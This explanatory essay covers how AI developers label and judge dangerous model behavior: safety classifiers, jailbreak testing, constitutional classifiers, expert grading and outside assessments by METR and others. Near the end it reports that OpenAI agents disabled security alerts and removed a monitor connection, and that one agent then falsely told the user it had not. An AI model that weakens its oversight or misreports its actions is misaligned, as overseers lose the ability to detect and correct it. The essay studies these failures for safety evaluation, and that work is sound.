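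Annotators disagreed much more about the adversarial examples (10.2%), which contractors had written to hide the injury. A miscommunication made this worse by removing the "Unsure" option from the test set, and Ziegler and colleagues report that many borderline examples got a "Yes". Counting doubtful examples as unsafe in training makes a classifier more cautious, but doing so in a test mixes them with obvious failures and makes the miss rate harder to interpret.

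### What the project got wrong

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, said that the team's first announcement had been too positive and that the team had fallen well short of its goal. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures or removed the worst ones. In about 40 minutes, a team member used the rewriting tool to create a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, which was low enough to pass.

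The classifier had not learned much from the attacks either, and the team thought the model was too small to learn more from about 6,000 examples. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier would have passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted attacks the team had kept out of training, although most were labeled injurious. Its low miss rate on ordinary stories therefore depended heavily on the threshold.

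The yes-or-no question caused some of the trouble. The instructions told contractors to lower the classifier's score as far as possible while keeping the passage injurious. A vague hint that someone's throat had been cut the day before counted as injurious just as a graphic death did, and it got past the classifier more easily. Contractors therefore produced mostly borderline examples, and the classifier had few extreme ones to learn from. The labels also could not show whether the remaining failures were less severe, so one researcher had to rate ten attacks on each classifier for severity from 1 to 10. The attacks on the later classifiers were somewhat milder.

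In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability* (2022), Ziegler said another mistake was defining injury so broadly that the test became unnecessarily hard. Ziegler would have preferred a narrow definition of catastrophe for testing and a wider one for training, so that the classifier learned to reject borderline cases as a safety margin. Under a narrow enough definition, perhaps none of the four missed sentences would have counted as a catastrophe. A developer worried about weapon recipes could train a classifier to reject even vague instructions, but count a miss as catastrophic only if the instructions were usable.

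### Where yes or no was enough

Binary labels worked best when the concept was simple and the annotator could see everything needed to apply it. The paddle in Pong was either in the forbidden zone or outside it. It was less clear whether a story contained an injury, but all the evidence was in four sentences, and a written rule settled many doubtful cases. When contractors hid the injury, annotators disagreed much more under the same rule.

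Both projects also assumed that people could recognize a catastrophe. Ziegler and colleagues explicitly assume that some process can detect catastrophes in any new example during training, even if it is too expensive to use all the time afterward. This is reasonable for cuts and bruises, but not for toxin recipes judged by laypeople.

### From labeled items to written rules

Some later classifiers rely much less on people labeling items one at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that generates training examples from written rules about permitted and harmful content. One classifier checks users' requests, and another checks the chatbot's replies. Large collections of harmless examples help limit false alarms.

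Developers who generate dangerous examples do not have to wait for real ones. If half the examples are dangerous, ρ in the cost formula falls to 2. Developers can also change a rule and generate new data, whereas a new definition of injury would have required people to relabel the stories. But a mistake in a rule can affect every example that depends on it. Generated examples may also be easier to recognize than real ones.

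Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may carry out an action. The classifier is a language model given the rules as instructions. Its first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and errs toward blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding.

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses among 52 real dangerous actions |
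|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, the opposite of Redwood's choice. A story generator can try another sentence when one is blocked, but a coding agent would be frustrating to use if a classifier blocked a quarter of its harmless actions. Anthropic's classifier also had to assess consent, which is harder to judge than the position of a paddle. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

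The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test contained no dangerous action that everyone had overlooked.

Even so, a later version of this classifier did far better than people approving actions as part of their work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without being told which behavior the study measured. Each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for permission. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

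The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. The overseers in the Atari experiment also had an easier task, because they were watching for one known catastrophe that came up about once in 166 observations of Pong. But the result is still a reason not to use routine approvals as safety labels. If a developer had trained a classifier on the testers' decisions, 86% of the dangerous commands would have been labeled "safe".

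## How developers judge dangerous behavior in practice

Having people label every item is slow, so developers have moved much of the work to models that apply human-written rules. People still decide many of the cases where models disagree, grade answers on dangerous technical subjects and write reports on developers' claims about risk. Developers publish less about the accuracy of these human judgments than about their classifiers.

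### Splitting the verdict into small questions

OpenAI described an early version of this approach in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). The researchers started from the kind of instructions they would have written for annotators. One simplified example covers requests that the chatbot should refuse outright. A short apology that says the chatbot can't help earns the top score of 7. Each fault, such as judgmental language, lowers the score by a point, and a refusal that contains disallowed content gets a 1.

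OpenAI then broke such rules into propositions, which are short statements about a reply that are either true or false, such as "it apologizes" or "it judges the user". A language model estimates whether each one is true. The developer combines the answers with the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total score = h + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here *h* is the helpfulness score, each φ is the answer to one proposition, and each *w* is a weight chosen to rank replies in the order the rules require. With made-up weights of +1 for an apology, −1 for a judgmental tone and −6 for disallowed content, a polite refusal gets 1 and a polite reply with disallowed content gets −5. The second reply still loses if it scores 4 points higher on helpfulness, but it wins if it scores 7 points higher. The weights therefore have to be large enough to outweigh the biggest helpfulness advantage a dangerous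 answer could have.

A chatbot trained this way had an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. The score depends on avoiding both unsafe replies and needless refusals, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the first chatbot gave unsafe replies less often.

Splitting a verdict into small questions helps most with tone and format. A model can tell whether a reply apologizes by reading it, but whether a reply contains usable weapon instructions may depend on whether the chemistry works, and splitting the verdict does not make the chemistry easier to judge. The example rule also gives both a minor lapse and a working recipe a score of 1.

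### From a constitution to a classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* uses written rules to generate training examples for two classifiers. One checks replies as the chatbot writes them, so it can stop an answer partway. It blocks many common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The other checks requests to catch attempts to get around the first. In automated tests, the two together cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

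The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describes a system that evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a reply can look harmless on its own. Classifiers that need little computation screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. Some of the first-stage classifiers are linear probes, which use the chatbot's internal activity instead of its text. The final system needs a fortieth of the computation of the researchers' baseline and refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

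A refusal rate of 0.05% is very low, but most of those refusals could be wrong. If one exchange in 100,000 were dangerous, a million exchanges would include 10 dangerous ones, so at most 10 of the 500 refusals would be right. Wrongly refusing fewer than one exchange in 2,000 may still be worthwhile if the system catches nearly all of the dangerous ones.

In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack on the defended model drew answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. The undefended model gave graders a fixed reference, which ordinary comparisons lack. But an attack that succeeded on seven of the eight questions would count as a failure, even though a single answer might be enough to do harm. The test is good evidence that no easy general bypass remained, but it doesn't measure how often the defense misses dangerous exchanges. Nobody knows that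 rate on real traffic, because nobody has counted the exchanges that were missed.

### When three models agree

Models that apply the same rules can still disagree, and some developers use those disagreements to choose which cases people review. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a test set called GuardZoo from 32,460 items in nine existing safety datasets, including prompts, conversations and logs of AI agents. To relabel every item, they had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each judge whether it was safe and, if not, which of 15 categories of harm applied. They accepted a label only when all three models agreed on both questions. The models agreed on 20,133 items (62%), and people decided the other 12,327.

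The models may have disagreed about safety in fewer than 38% of cases, because an item also went to people if all three models labeled it unsafe but one added a second category. This probably happened often, since about 35% of the unsafe items ended up in more than one category.

Unanimity removes errors that only one or two of the models make. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 unsafe items and each model misses 10% of them. The table counts only disputes about whether these items are safe.

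| How the models err | Unsafe items that all three pass | Unsafe items sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 2,700 |
| All on the same subtle items | 1,000 | 0 |

The models are equally accurate in both rows. The second row has a hundred times as many wrong labels, yet it would look like the cleaner dataset because no labels were disputed. Using models from three companies should reduce errors specific to one company, but it can't remove a mistake that all three learned from similar text. The audit of HaloGuard's test labels couldn't catch such shared mistakes either, because it covered only disagreements.

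Mo and colleagues report no human check of the unanimous labels. A small one would have been informative. If experts had checked a random sample of 300 and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1%, though 1% of the labels would still be about 200 items.

Some developers check a sample of their labels. For the dataset in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a doctoral student and an undergraduate in computer science each reviewed 128 items and agreed with 128 and 127 of the existing labels, respectively. Even with no errors in 128 items, the true error rate could be as high as 2.3%. The labels also came with explanations, and it is easier to go along with an explained label than to judge an item from scratch. Neither reviewer was a specialist in weapons or disease.

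The people who settled GuardZoo's disputes, whom Mo and colleagues call expert judges, came from a data company's team with a stable core of 20 to 30 annotators. More than 80% of the team had at least a bachelor's degree, and everyone had trained on the categories and passed an exam. The researchers reviewed the first 200 conversations and then inspected new labels daily. This should have kept the annotators consistent, but the paper mentions no training in chemistry, biology or security and doesn't report how often they agreed. GuardZoo also puts weapons in the same category as drugs and other physical harm, so a good score in that category could hide poor recognition of weapon instructions.

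Classifiers trained on GuardZoo did much worse on unfamiliar sources. The researchers' own largest system had an F1 of 91.5 on unsafe items from its training sources and 66.3 on two datasets held out of training. The F1 of an ordinary classifier, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.3 to 36.9. Some of the drop occurred because unsafe items were rarer in the held-out datasets, and F1 tends to fall as the target becomes rarer. The published scores imply that at most about 26% of the held-out items were unsafe, compared with more than half of the others.

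### Experts on dangerous knowledge

Specialists can agree very closely when the answer follows from the documents they are given. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three annotators with experience in security and access control independently decided whether a written policy allowed a particular request. They were unanimous on 186 of 200 cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. They then discussed the other 14 and overturned the majority's verdict in 3. Readers could not detect such reversals in a dataset that reports only majority labels.

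The researchers also translated the labels into fifty formal policy rules. Two separately written programs applied these rules and reproduced all 198 labels that the rules could settle. In the other two cases, the experts had called the request lawful, but a stricter reading of who had issued an approval left the answer open. This check shows the labels are consistent with one another. It is possible only because permission depends on a policy that someone can write down, so it would not work for a question such as whether a toxin recipe works, which no policy determines.

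Agreement is lower when experts grade model answers on hazardous subjects. The three chemical and biological safety experts whom Jin and colleagues recruited had a kappa of 0.68 on their verdicts. If the verdicts were about evenly divided, that means they agreed 84% of the time. If, in addition, their errors were independent and equally common, each expert was wrong about 9% of the time, because

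1 − 2 × 0.088 × (1 − 0.088) ≈ 0.84

A majority of three such experts would be wrong only about 2% of the time. These figures are optimistic because experts can share a mistake.

Few published studies compare experts and laypeople grading the same dangerous answers, so it is hard to say how much accuracy a developer loses by hiring laypeople, who cost less. Indirect evidence suggests the loss is large. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, for example, laypeople did no better than GPT-4 alone even after hours of research, though none of the questions concerned weapons.

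Developers hire specialist organizations to answer some technical questions. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 that covered offensive cybersecurity and whether the model's plans for laboratory work were feasible. The outside teams use their own methods, which helps when a developer's methods share a flaw but makes it hard to compare one team's accuracy with another's.

A developer cannot settle disputes between experts by having someone make a weapon. It could instead ask the same experts to grade harmless laboratory protocols of similar difficulty whose results are already known, including some with planted faults. This would show how often the experts are wrong rather than how often they agree, although their accuracy on harmless protocols might not fully carry over to dangerous ones.

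### Reports by outside assessors

Some judgments are written reports on a developer's models as a whole. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster progress can raise the risk of severe harm because it leaves less time to find a model's faults before the next one arrives.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. Over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of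 its models.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a more serious limitation, because another analyst might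 have interpreted that evidence differently.

### Just under the threshold

METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The assessors agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but they thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

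The dispute shows that a yes-or-no verdict can hide how close to the threshold, and how uncertain, the underlying estimate is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that METR had read. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In private, its central estimate was just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

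Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate. A reader told only that the figure is below the threshold cannot tell whether it is 1.97 or 1.2. The uncertainty in the estimate was also far larger than the 0.03 gap between it and the threshold.

In May, METR found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's argument relied partly on a survey about the use of AI models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR could identify where the argument failed because it had access to Anthropic's reasoning as well as its conclusion.

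### Access and redaction

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of the promise.

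Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation, along with many transcripts from training and testing. OpenAI may refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI approves the individual staff members but does not pay them. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

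Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control. The table compares these two pilots with three earlier METR assessments.

| Assessment | Access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model and its raw reasoning, plus a company questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
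| METR on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and 10 business days with the model | Anthropic could edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the final text |
| METR on Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Eleven weeks, internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
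| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks, a handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because a developer's newest system may be the one outsiders most need to know about. If Transluce finds a problem in such a model, the board committee will learn of it, but Transluce cannot tell the public.

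### Checking the assessors

Greater access makes a report better informed, but readers still need a way to check whether its judgments are accurate. They can compare a numerical estimate, such as METR's, with later evidence. They can also recompute trends in public benchmark scores, but not the part of the analysis that uses unpublished data.

A verdict that catastrophic risk is low is much harder to check. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe over the next year at 1% and another at 10%. A year without a catastrophe was 99% likely by the first estimate and 90% likely by the second, so it favors the first by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 32 independent cases like this, all without a catastrophe, to favor the first estimate by 20 to 1.

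Two faster checks are possible. A second team could examine the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions, to measure how often the two agree. The developer could also plant known problems in some of the records and count how many the assessors missed, as researchers have done with people who write critiques. This would measure the miss rate, at least for problems like the planted ones. Transluce's published terms include neither check, but they do provide for reporting the conditions of the work, which helps readers see what the assessors had no chance to find.

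### What an agent reports and what it did

Assessors who read agents' transcripts, like annotators, have to decide how far to trust what an agent wrote about its own work. An OpenAI disclosure in October 2026 illustrates the problem. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team while working on a repair, because it applied an instruction not to send messages that had been given for an earlier, different step. Another agent removed a program's connection to a monitor while moving it to a new system, then told the user that it had not. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents occurred in internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not class them among its most severe.

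An annotator who read only the second agent's closing message would have had no reason to mark it unsafe. An annotator can settle the question by comparing the program before and after the agent's changes, without judging whether the agent was honest.

How informative an agent's denial is depends on how often agents that weaken monitoring admit it. Suppose agents weaken monitoring in one session out of 1,000 and deny it in half of those cases, while agents in all other sessions truthfully say they changed nothing. A denial then lowers the chance that monitoring was weakened from 0.1% to about 0.05%. If agents that weaken monitoring always deny it, a denial provides no information. Basing training labels on these accounts would teach the model to deny, because annotators would mark admissions as unsafe and denials they believe as safe.

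It helps to ask annotators separate questions, as in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, because choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" requires them to answer four questions at once. The first is whether the monitoring was weaker afterward, which they can check in the log and the code. The second is whether the user's instructions had authorized the change. People could reasonably disagree about this, since both agents had read routine instructions as permission. The third is whether the agent's report was true, which they can check against the record. The fourth is why the agent did it, which the record may not show. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but it also said that it had no satisfying explanation.

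Logged actions are better evidence than an agent's account only if the log is complete. The first agent had switched off some of the alerts that normally notify people of such behavior. A developer that counts incidents by counting alerts will therefore undercount them, and may miss those in which an agent interfered with the alerts.
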